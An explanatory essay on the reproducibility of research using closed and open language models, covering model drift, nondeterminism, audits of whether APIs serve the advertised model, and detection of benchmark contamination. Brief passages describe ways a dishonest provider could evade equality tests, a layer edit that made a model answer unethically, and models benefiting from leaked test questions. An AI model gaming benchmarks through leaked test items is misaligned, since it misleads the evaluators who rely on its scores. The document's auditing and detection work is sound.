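*The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) examines how much the lack of weights restricts research by recording how researchers used models in published papers. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, who work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, started with about 550 papers from 2019 to 2024 that mentioned one of eight open-weight model families, including GPT-2, Llama and Mistral. They found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights.

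| Use | Share of the 258 papers | Can researchers do it through a company's API? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model for a task or subject | 67% | To a limited extent |
| Examining its internal workings | 27% | To a limited extent |
| Compressing it so that it needs less memory or computing power | 27% | No |
| Modifying it in other ways | 16% | No |
| Continuing its pretraining on large new datasets | 8% | No |
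| Combining it with other models | 8% | No |
| Testing how it runs on different hardware | 1% | No |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.)

For comparison, the CSET team looked at about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found 137 that used one. In almost all of these, researchers only prompted the model and studied its answers. None of the papers on GPT-4 and Claude 3 involved fine-tuning those models. Because some closed models could be fine-tuned through an API, the team searched separately for such work and found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned GPT-3 family models.

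The contrast results partly from the method. The team excluded papers that only prompted an open-weight model, so the percentages describe research that needed weights, not all research on these models. The review does establish the range of things that people do with weights and can't do without them.

In several of the experiments, researchers altered a model and observed the effects, which helps them explain a behaviour rather than only describe it. One group edited single layers of a model and found that even small changes in a specific layer could make it give unethical answers on subjects including biotechnology and finance. Another group tracked the weights during training to see which data had influenced the model's behaviour. A third group used a model's internals to design images that controlled its output more than 80% of the time. With a closed model, they could have tested images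 by trial and error, but they could not have calculated which changes to make.

Most of the open-weight models in the review had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They appeal to researchers partly because a university can run them on a few chips. The strongest closed models are generally larger, and a mechanism that researchers find in a small model may not exist in a large one. The papers are also old by now, and 49 of them used GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

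### The debate over using closed models

In one paper in the CSET review, a team at Ohio State University fine-tuned several open-weight models on chemistry and reported that one of them beat GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on many chemistry tasks. This result is useful to a chemist who needs a tool, but it is much weaker evidence about the training method than a comparison with the same open-weight model before fine-tuning, because GPT-4 and Claude differ from the new model in many unknown ways.

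Rogers made this argument in general terms in April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out. Papers on language processing usually present a new method by showing that it beats a *baseline*, an existing system on the same test. Rogers proposed that reviewers should not be able to insist on a baseline that is closed or that nobody could reasonably reproduce. The closed model might already use the supposedly new method. If it doesn't, the difference in scores could still come from its size, its data or a lucky random starting point. And it may have seen the test questions. On this view GPT-4's score shows only that some unknown mixture of current methods and data can reach that level. (Rogers calls the score an "upper bound", but strictly it shows the least that current methods can do, not the most.)

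Rogers also argued that testing a closed model can compromise the test. Researchers have to send their questions to the company, which may keep and train on them. OpenAI had just changed its API policy so that it would not train on customers' data by default, but a single careless researcher using a channel without that protection could still expose a public benchmark to training.

Rogers argues that research on a model's faults has a related drawback, because the company can fix the reported cases without fixing their cause, leaving the finding out of date before it is published. This seems a weaker reason to avoid closed models, since users benefit from some of these fixes. Rogers still considers independent study of commercial systems necessary, and recommends work that a quick patch can't make obsolete, such as studies of whether people trust a chatbot's answers too much.

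ACL Rolling Review has since adopted a version of the proposal. Under its guidelines, reviewers can reasonably request a comparison with a closed model only if it bears directly on the paper's claims. Michaelov and colleagues know of no other research venue with a policy on closed models.

A milder position is that researchers may use closed models if they explain why they need to. *Using proprietary language models in academic research requires explicit justification* (Palmer, Smith and Spirling, 2024) takes this position. Spirling had also urged researchers to build open models together so that their work would not depend on a company's goodwill, as ChemistryViews reported in *Open-Source AI Models for Scientific Advancement*. Michaelov and colleagues provide a checklist for authors to justify their use of closed models. They want reviewers to be able to reject a paper that draws conclusions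 from a closed model but doesn't address the problems above.

In psychology, researchers increasingly use language models as instruments to rate texts or even stand in for human subjects. McLoughlin, Palmer and colleagues (2026), in *Proprietary LLMs impede scientific transparency and reproducibility*, want psychologists to prioritise open models and standardise what they report. Crockett, one of those colleagues, adds in *Making Automation Work for Social Scientists* (2026) that companies adjust their models for commercial reasons and scientists have no say in it. Because a company can change its model in the middle of a study, the model is a poor instrument, whatever the company's motives.

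*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* describes how a closed model could lead psychologists to a wrong conclusion. Suppose people do well on a language task, and researchers want to know whether this takes more than familiarity with which words tend to go together. They can give the task to a language model, which learned from such patterns. If the model does as well as people, word patterns may be enough. But if the model did well because it had already seen the test, the researchers could wrongly dismiss a human ability that the task requires.

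Three of the critics, Crockett, McLoughlin and Spirling, have also worked with Feuerriegel, Barrie and many others on a compromise, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Such a checklist can get researchers to report everything they know about a model, but not what the company hasn't told them.

There are still good reasons to study closed models, the simplest being that people use them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, analysed data from OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Closed models accounted for about 80% of use, as Eastwood reports in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* The figure is rough, because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market. Researchers who want to know how chatbots affect students or patients should study the ones those people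 use, including their filters and hidden prompts. Michaelov and colleagues agree, and point out that a single example can be enough when the subject is harm. Even one instance of dangerous medical advice from a popular product is worth reporting.

The strongest models also tend to be closed. Eastwood says that open models perform about 90% as well as closed ones at release and soon catch up. Fully open models lag further, and *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to using models for rating words, calls this their main disadvantage. Michaelov and colleagues reply that a closed model's reported performance is not by itself a good reason to choose it, since outsiders can't make a reliable comparison. Their argument is fair for most research, but not for a question like "can any AI system do this yet?", because a weaker open model's failure would not answer it.

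Vilhuber, who has experience checking whether others can reproduce the results in economics papers, thinks that language models magnify existing problems with reproducibility but don't create new ones. As *Curation and Reproducibility in an Artificial Intelligence World* describes, economists already rely on commercial software that can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and on confidential data that researchers can sometimes see only in a secure room. They also often neglect the parts they control. Only about 31% of the replication packages in top economics journals include a main script that runs the whole analysis. Vilhuber thinks that keeping careful records of prompts, settings and versions helps a lot. Researchers who choose a downloadable model for reproducibility may have to accept worse results.

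The comparison with confidential data holds up to a point. A second economist with permission to enter the secure room can examine the same data if the archive has kept them, but a second researcher who pays for a closed model may find that the company has replaced it. Good records can show that the model was replaced, but they cannot restore it.

Open weights do not guarantee a reliable score either. Michaelov and colleagues' table gives an unqualified "yes" for evaluating an open-weight model, but elsewhere in the paper they acknowledge that an unknown overlap between training data and test questions can seriously distort a score. Rogers's stricter definition of "open" requires documentation of the training data, so DeepSeek-R1 would not qualify. People can rerun R1 on a benchmark, but if its training data included the questions, every run will produce a misleading score.

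*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of which models appear in scientific papers, warns against equating open weights with open science. Researchers need a fully open model, such as OLMo or Pythia, to search the training data for test questions.

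## Repeating published experiments on commercial models

Critics of closed models warn that other researchers will struggle to repeat experiments on them. Angermeir and colleagues tested this on 85 software-engineering papers from 2024 that reported experiments with language models. Most of the papers used OpenAI's models. The team could run the code from only five papers and could not fully reproduce the results of any of them.

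### Eighty-five papers and five reruns

The 85 papers came from two leading software-engineering conferences, 78 from ICSE and seven from ASE. The team added the ASE papers because so few of the ICSE papers had usable code, and took only ones with an ACM badge for their published materials. That should have made the sample look better than the field as a whole. Sixty-nine of the papers used OpenAI's models. Of those, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data, and five of the 18 ran.

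For each of the five, the researchers packed the code into a container, a software environment that works the same way on different computers. They repaired what they could without changing the experiment, and a colleague reviewed the repairs. They did not ask the original authors for help because this could have biased the outcome. Then they ran all or part of each experiment up to 30 times, or until the bill reached $500. The five together cost less than $600, so money was not the main obstacle.

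A single rerun would have provided little evidence, because a model's answers vary from run to run. The team used a statistical method, the Bayesian bootstrap, to estimate how much each score varies by chance. Suppose 30 runs produce 30 scores. The method gives each score a random weight, with the weights adding up to one, and finds the percentiles of the weighted scores. It does this 10,000 times with new weights and averages the percentiles. The averaged 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles bound an interval that should contain the scores of about 95% of runs. If the published score falls inside the interval, the team considers it likely to be reproducible.

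The largest discrepancy was in a study of how well models translate programs between programming languages. The study reported that 79.9% of GPT-4's translations from Python were successful. Each run cost about $30, so Angermeir and colleagues repeated only the translations from Python and Go, 15 times. For Python, their interval was 45.6% to 55.3%, and their best run reached 56%. For Go, the published score was 85.5%, and their interval was 50.1% to 54.5%.

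Chance can't plausibly explain a gap of 24 points between the published Python score and the best of 15 runs, but a different model snapshot or test environment might. The original paper identified the model only as "GPT-4", so Angermeir and colleagues had to guess at a snapshot and used gpt-4-0613, which could have written worse translations. The paper also came without a ready-made environment for running programs in all five languages, so they built one, which could have rejected good translations. They do not establish which happened. If the original team kept its translations, someone could check by running them in the new environment.

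| What the models had to do | Runs | Approximate cost | Published scores inside the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate programs | 15 | $450 | 0 of 2 |
| Summarise code | 30 | $30 | None |
| Write regular expressions (text-search patterns) | 30 | $30 | 5 of 26 |
| Find security flaws in C and C++ code | 30 | $36 | About two-thirds |
| Parse computer logs | 30 | $40 | 25 of 32 |

The team counts the last two studies as partly reproducible and the others as not reproducible. These labels don't show how much the scores varied, and a published score is more likely to fall inside a wide interval. In the security study, one measure of precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50% to 82% across the 30 runs. That interval includes the published figure of 75.2%, but it would also include almost any other plausible figure. The log-parsing scores hardly varied, so a published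 score of 0.881 counts as a failure because the interval starts at 0.896. Most people would find the log-parsing study more dependable than the security study, even with its failures.

It also matters whether a study's conclusion still holds when its scores aren't reproduced. In the study of regular expressions, most scores were off but the trends were the same. The main claim of the code-summary study was that adding certain information about the code to the prompt improves the summaries. In the reruns, this information still helped a little with Java but made the summaries of Python and PHP code worse. Angermeir and colleagues suspect this was because they had a newer version of GPT-3.5, which needed different prompts.

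### Missing code and retired models

Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with OpenAI and would have remained with a fully open model. Of the 85 papers, 35 came without code or data, and another 15 had materials too incomplete to repair. Eight did not name the model and wrote something like "ChatGPT" or "LLM". Only 29 gave the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. Among the 18 papers that had looked complete, six lacked files, six had problems with the versions of the software libraries they needed, and five had bugs in the code.

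ACM's badges were little help in finding the good papers. A year after the conferences, half of the papers with the badge for "reusable" materials did not meet the badge's requirements. Some were missing files, and others had materials that did not work.

Angermeir and colleagues consider retired models the only obstacle specific to commercial models, and they list five of the 18 papers as affected. The code-summary study mostly used OpenAI's code-davinci-002, which had been retired, so the team could repeat only a comparison that used a later model. The study of regular expressions partly used text-davinci-003, which had also been retired.

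Ten of the 18 papers did not give the exact model version in their code. The researchers were responsible for this omission, but it does more damage with a commercial model because of the versioning problem. Angermeir and colleagues could not check OpenAI's promise about snapshots because too few of the papers had named a snapshot.

Researchers' own failings harmed the reproducibility of far more papers than OpenAI did. But a retired model only becomes a problem once a paper has working code, and most of these papers didn't have it. If all researchers published complete materials, retirement would probably become the main obstacle, and the problem grows with time. The sample covers only two conferences and one company's models, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are no longer current. Still, nothing about newer models makes researchers more likely to publish their code.

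### When a model's behaviour changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that a commercial model can change under the same name. It compares the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For the first version of the paper, the researchers asked the models whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Many users already suspected that OpenAI had made GPT-4 worse to save money, and took this result as proof.

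Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would get a perfect score. They also tested the models on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, chosen to have no factor below 30 so that the last digit would not reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. Neither version actually checked for factors, though the March version often wrote as if it had.

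Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities from its behaviour. Capabilities come mostly from pretraining, which is too expensive to repeat for an update. Behaviour also depends on fine-tuning, which companies redo often and which can bring out or suppress a capability. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper contained no evidence of a lost capability. The paper's programming test had a similar weakness. The June version had begun to add explanatory text around its code, and the test counted such answers as failures even if the code was correct.

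Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, adding 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's score now fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. About two-thirds of the composite numbers in that range are divisible by 2 or 5, so someone who answered "composite" to those and "prime" to everything else would also score about 84%. The revised result is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation.

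Another test in the revised paper, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range, is harder to dismiss. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 gives 1 + 9 = 10, and 10 gives 1 + 0 = 1. Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% to 35.2%, and its average answer shrank from 2,163 characters to 10. In March it wrote out its working, as instructed, but in June it gave only a number. Asking for the working raised accuracy by 56.6 percentage points in March but by only 3.2 in June.

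Even this does not prove that GPT-4 had lost the capability, since a different prompt might have made the June version write out its working again. To show a loss, researchers would have to try many prompts and fail with all of them. Either way, someone repeating the experiment can no longer get the published result with the published prompt, and changing the prompt makes it a new experiment. Chen and colleagues could compare the two versions only because OpenAI still offered both. At the time, it kept old snapshots for a few months.

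Companies sometimes report such changes themselves. In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude's answers worse. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues*. Anthropic denied reducing quality on purpose, saying it never does so "due to demand, time of day, or server load" (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, 2025).

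The next episode, in spring 2026, involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because the tool sometimes thought for so long that it seemed frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for over an hour. This made Claude forgetful and repetitive until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.
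- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more, and the text between its actions to 25. One later test showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic says that none of this affected the API, but a researcher who tested the models in Claude Code that spring could have got different results from one week to the next. Anthropic's internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported, and the company took over a week to find the cause of the bug. Outsiders, who can't see the system's code or its change log, would have had much less chance of finding it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar episodes go unreported.

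### Why identical requests get different answers

Two identical requests can produce different answers even if the company has changed nothing. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the system normally draws each token at random according to the model's probabilities. At temperature zero, it always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text.

In practice, the same model often gives different answers depending on who runs it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran two small open-weight models on their own machines, always taking the most probable token, and sent the same 100 prompts to companies that offered those models. The companies' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' machines.

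The underlying reason is that computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the result. If a computer starts with 10^20, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10^20 before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model does an enormous number of additions for each token.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He and others on the AI company Thinking Machines' *Connectionism* blog, showed that the order can change between two identical requests because of the batch, the group of requests that a server processes together. The size of the batch depends on how busy the server is, and the software splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that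 moment. Willison quotes the post's point that batch size has this effect on other kinds of chip too. The post also showed that a common earlier explanation was mostly wrong. That explanation was that a graphics chip does many calculations in parallel and they finish in an unpredictable order, but the calculations typically give the same result every time for the same batch.

The differences are usually tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally probable. A change in the last digit can then put the other token first. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the two answers can diverge completely from that point.

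Thinking Machines sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. It then rewrote the software so that the batch size no longer affected the order in which numbers were added, and all 1,000 answers were identical. These figures come from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page by the software vendor Morph about Thinking Machines' post, which also reports that full repeatability requires about 34% more computation. A company that serves millions of customers has a clear reason not to use that much extra computation by default.

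Reusing saved calculations can also change a model's answers. Servers often save their calculations for the beginning of a prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes an experiment in which this reuse changed some answers even though requests were sent one at a time, so that the batch size could not vary. It also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points, which is more than the gap between many competing models.

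*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect on probabilities across several models and chips. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved significantly. So a model will usually repeat its answer when it strongly favours one, but may not when its probabilities are more evenly split. The effect was about the same size for all the models.

OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may get slightly different answers. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI also lets them set a "seed" for the random draws and returns a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice changes to the system. These tools help track differences but can't guarantee identical answers. For most research, the practical solution is to run the experiment many times and report the spread of results, because researchers can't expect exact matches from a shared server.

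### Testing whether an API serves the model it names

A customer who requests a particular model can't see which model produces the answers. A company that hosts someone else's model might save money by serving a smaller one, or by *quantizing* the requested one, which means storing its weights with fewer digits. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for such changes that needs only the text of the answers.

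The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the API, and as many from a trusted copy of the model. The test measures the similarity of two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

distance = S(trusted, trusted) + S(API, API) − 2 × S(trusted, API),

where each S is the average similarity between answers from the two sources in brackets. If both sources run the same model, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose that two answers from the same source agree at 20 positions on average, but an answer from each source agree at only 15. The distance is then 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To see whether this could be chance, the tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two groups, and calculates the distance again, many times over. If the real distance is larger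 than 95% of the random ones, the test concludes that the models differ.

By design, this version of the test wrongly flags about 5% of honest services. In simulations, it caught a median of 77.4% of models that were quantized or had a hidden watermark in their text. It did much worse with the mildest kind of quantization, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. It always detected a swap between unrelated models, but caught only about three-quarters of swaps between some versions of Llama.

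These error rates matter most when cheating is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 services have altered their models. The test would catch about 39 of them but also flag about 48 of the 950 honest services, so most flagged services would be honest.

For their audit of real services in summer 2024, Gao and colleagues lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test ten times. They tested 31 endpoints, each being one model on one company's service, and flagged 11. Chance alone would probably have produced less than one. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and all of Together AI's passed. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 was. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI. The test code is public, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

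A failed test does not show why the answers differ. The company may have quantized the model or made a mistake with the sampling settings. Cai and colleagues found large distances between copies of the same model even at reputable companies, and concluded that nobody should fully trust the test.

Cai and colleagues also examined how a dishonest company could avoid detection. If it sent only 20% of requests to a quantized model, the test flagged it about 5% of the time, no more often than an honest company. For some smaller models, the test rarely detected quantization even when it affected every request, a much worse result than Gao and colleagues had reported. Asking the model for its name doesn't help either, because a company can add a hidden instruction to give a false one. Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell quantized models from the originals by their writing, but the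 classifiers did no better than chance.

Benchmarks are just as poor at revealing quantization. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and a quantized version scored 77.84%. This is reassuring for someone who only wants to repeat an MMLU score. But a company could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model.

### Resellers and closed models

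All of these tests need trusted answers for comparison. Outsiders can't run a closed model themselves, so they can only compare a reseller's answers with those from the official API, or the official API's current answers with its past ones.

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models like GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Using one isn't misconduct in itself, but neither the researchers nor their readers can be sure which model produced the results.

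Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints from three of the services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to chosen questions. Eleven appeared to run a different model from the one advertised. Two endpoints advertised as GPT-5, for example, looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. To measure the error rates, the team set up its own endpoints and secretly swapped the models on some.

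| Test | Honest endpoints wrongly flagged | Swapped endpoints missed |
|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 3.00% | 5.00% |
| Model equality testing | 4.67% | 18.67% |

The team's own endpoints covered only three claimed models, so the error rates for the real services could be higher, and some results suggest they are. LLMmap identified one supposed GPT-5-mini as GPT-5 and one supposed GPT-4o-mini as GPT-4o. A reseller has no financial reason to replace a cheap model with an expensive one, so LLMmap was probably wrong in both cases.

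Passing the identity test didn't guarantee the right results either. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's official API but about 37% through all three resellers, even though LLMmap identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at each one. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. A different model can also score about the same as the real one. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini appeared to be Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model that scores within two points of the real GPT-4o-mini on a science benchmark. Researchers who repeat a result through a reseller therefore need to check both the model's identity and its scores on the task. It is simplest to use the official API.

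Newer audits also try to estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to another model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) presents one that flagged 78% of model swaps and only 8% of small changes in temperature. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort had changed. A flag could therefore mean a different model or a different setting, although the audit's estimate of the diverted share was much higher for real swaps.

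Token probabilities are much more informative than text for detecting changes in a model over time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly request a single token and track the average of the log probabilities that the API returns. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Because it doesn't need the weights, it could show whether a closed model has changed since a study came out, if someone had been monitoring the model from the start. It works only if the company returns log probabilities. According to Cai and colleagues, in March 2025 OpenAI returned them for the top 20 tokens and Anthropic returned none. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes an alternative for APIs that return only text.

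Cai and colleagues think special hardware is the most reliable solution. Some chips have a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed area that can certify which program and which weights it is running. In their test with a small Llama model, using this reduced a server's total output by less than 3% when it was busy and by about 15% when it had a single user. Customers would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company that runs the model. In principle, this could work for closed models too. A company could publish a cryptographic hash of its secret weights, a short code that would change if the weights did, and researchers could confirm that two experiments had used the same model without seeing the weights. The company would have to install the hardware, offer the certificates, and make enough of its serving software public for outsiders to check what the certificates cover.

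## Testing for benchmark leakage when the training data are secret

A benchmark score may be misleading even after a researcher has confirmed the model's identity and reproduced the score. If the training data contained the test questions or their answers (contamination), the model can recall answers it couldn't have worked out.

### How leaked questions raise a score

Suppose 20% of a test's questions leaked into a model's training data. The model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the rest, so it scores 0.20 × 95% + 0.80 × 60% = 67%. A model that saw none of the questions in training but can solve 67% of them gets the same score. Only new questions can distinguish the two models, because the first would score 60% on them and the second 67%.

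A model's benchmark score is c × m + (1 − c) × a, where c is the share of questions that leaked into its training data, m is its accuracy on those questions, and a is its accuracy on the others. Outsiders know the score but not c, m, or a. The company could search its training data for the questions, exclude the ones it found, and report the model's accuracy on the rest.

The leak adds c × (m − a) to the score, which is seven points in the example. A model that could have solved nearly all the questions anyway gains almost nothing. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small open-weight model with and without test questions from six benchmarks. The leaked questions added 8.82 points on average. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that larger models gain more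 from contamination.

Benchmark questions can leak without anyone cheating. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a search tool for very large collections of web text and traces leaked questions to several sources. Some benchmarks took their questions from the web, others ended up in online quizzes, and blogs and papers quote questions as examples. Most of the leaked entries included the answer.

Outsiders can't search a closed model's training data, so they have to infer a leak from the model's behaviour. But a suspicious score can have other causes, such as extensive training on similar problems.

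### Four tests from outside

| Test | Does it need token probabilities? | What can cause a false alarm | What can hide a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written after the training cutoff | No | The new questions are harder | The real cutoff is later than the tester thinks |
| Freshly written twins of an old test | No | The twins are harder, or the model practised the old test's style | The model can solve the twins too |
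| Prompting for verbatim recall | No | The text is easy to guess | Output filters, or learning without memorising the wording |
| Exchangeability test | Yes | The published order was not random | The test appeared only once, or in other words |

The simplest safeguard is to test a model on questions written after its training cutoff. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) describes a benchmark that its makers rebuild from the latest six months of scientific papers, with tasks such as putting shuffled passages back in order. The method depends on knowing the cutoff, which some companies don't disclose. It also fails if the model can search the web during the test. *Glasseek* (2026) describes search agents that look for a benchmark's answer files online, and a harness that blocks the sites where those files are usually found.

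A twin test is also meant to match the original's difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes one made for GSM8k, OpenAI's 2021 set of school arithmetic problems. Annotators hired by the data company Scale AI saw three GSM8k problems and wrote new ones with the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators solved each new problem without seeing the answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the answers differed. After further checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained, and these became GSM1k.

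The new problems closely resembled the old ones. Annotators trying to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones.

Some models did up to 8% worse on GSM1k than on GSM8k, with the Phi and Mistral families showing the most consistent drops. The strongest models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude, showed little or no drop. Zhang and colleagues suggest that either these models had seen GSM8k but could solve new problems anyway, or their makers had filtered the data more carefully. They lean towards the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Comparing scores on the two tests can therefore show that a model's GSM8k score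 isn't inflated, but not that GSM8k was absent from its training data.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects. The researchers reworded the problem descriptions, renamed files and functions, and reordered or rewrote code without changing what it did. The share of problems solved then fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points across four models, including GPT-5.1. The same changes did not lower scores on problems newer than the models, so they don't seem to make the work much harder in themselves. Some of the drop could still come from ordinary familiarity with famous projects rather than leakage, just as a programmer who knows Django well would struggle for a while if somebody renamed everything in it.

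Testers get the most vivid evidence of leakage by giving the model part of a test question, or just its number, and asking it to recite the rest verbatim. Success is informative if the text is long and hard to guess, but failure is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen the question. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) point out in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat* that some closed models have filters that stop them from reproducing their training text, and that a model can benefit from questions it can't recite.

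*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports an extreme case. The researchers gave base models, which are pretrained but not fine-tuned for chat, a few solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next questions in the test. Across all the runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including the reference solutions and a typo ("examble"). DeepSeek's base model reproduced 9.1%. It is hard to see how ERNIE could have done this without being trained on the test.

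The researchers also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked question marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last among four models. This method underestimates ability, since a model could have solved some leaked questions unaided. It would give the model in the worked example 48%, although its ability is 60%. On GSM8k, the published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered 91% of all questions and about 86% of those it didn't recite. It may have seen some of those questions as well, but the real inflation could be much smaller than its fall in the ranking suggests.

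Outsiders usually can't repeat this experiment on closed models, because companies rarely sell access to the base versions. A model's written reasoning can also reveal a leak. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the researchers asked the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, and an automatic judge looked for rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. It found such rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for the earlier Kimi K3. One example is the permitted range of each voice in a four-part harmony. The model could have guessed those ranges, which are textbook material, but guessing is a less likely explanation for the increase from 6 tasks to 34.

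The exchangeability test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that the order of questions in a test file usually means nothing. A model that has never seen the file should give the published order no higher a probability than a shuffled one. The tester obtains the probability the model gives to the whole file in its published order and in, for example, 99 random orders. If the model is clean, the published order has a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100.

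A more sensitive version splits the file into about 50 pieces and calculates, for each piece,

s = log P(published order) − average of log P(shuffled orders).

For a clean model, s should average zero, so a clearly positive average indicates that the model saw the file.

The great advantage of this test is its known rate of false alarms. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that most statistical tests for training data have no such known rate. To measure it, researchers would need a copy of the model trained without the text in question, which nobody can afford to train. They accept verbatim extraction of the text as sound evidence, as well as tests that use marker text planted in the data beforehand.

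Oren and colleagues checked their test's sensitivity by training a model on data that included ten test sets, each repeated between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared ten times or more and missed all three that appeared once. Later runs put the threshold at around four copies. The test found little contamination in open-weight models such as LLaMA 2. It can't detect paraphrased questions, and it works only if the questions in the test file are in random order, which is probably not the case for at least 14 of the 57 parts of the MMLU benchmark.

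The test requires the probability of every token in text the tester supplies, despite the "black box" in the paper's title. Closed APIs don't provide these probabilities, so the only one of the four tests with a guaranteed false-alarm rate can't be used on closed models, where it is most needed.

### The latest attempts on closed models

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, November 2026) presents a test that needs only text. The model predicts the next token at chosen points in a document, first with the document alone and then with three similar documents in front of it. The extra documents tend to help if the text is new to the model, but tend to turn correct predictions into wrong ones if the model has memorised it. The test counts how often each happens.

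Only about a tenth of positions change, so the researchers save money by choosing 16 promising ones in each document. With 100 documents, an audit takes at most 3,200 requests. On 11 open models with known training data, the test ranked a dataset used in training above an unused one about 95% of the time. Earlier text-only methods did so between 56% and 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Even two common methods that use token probabilities reached only about 60%.

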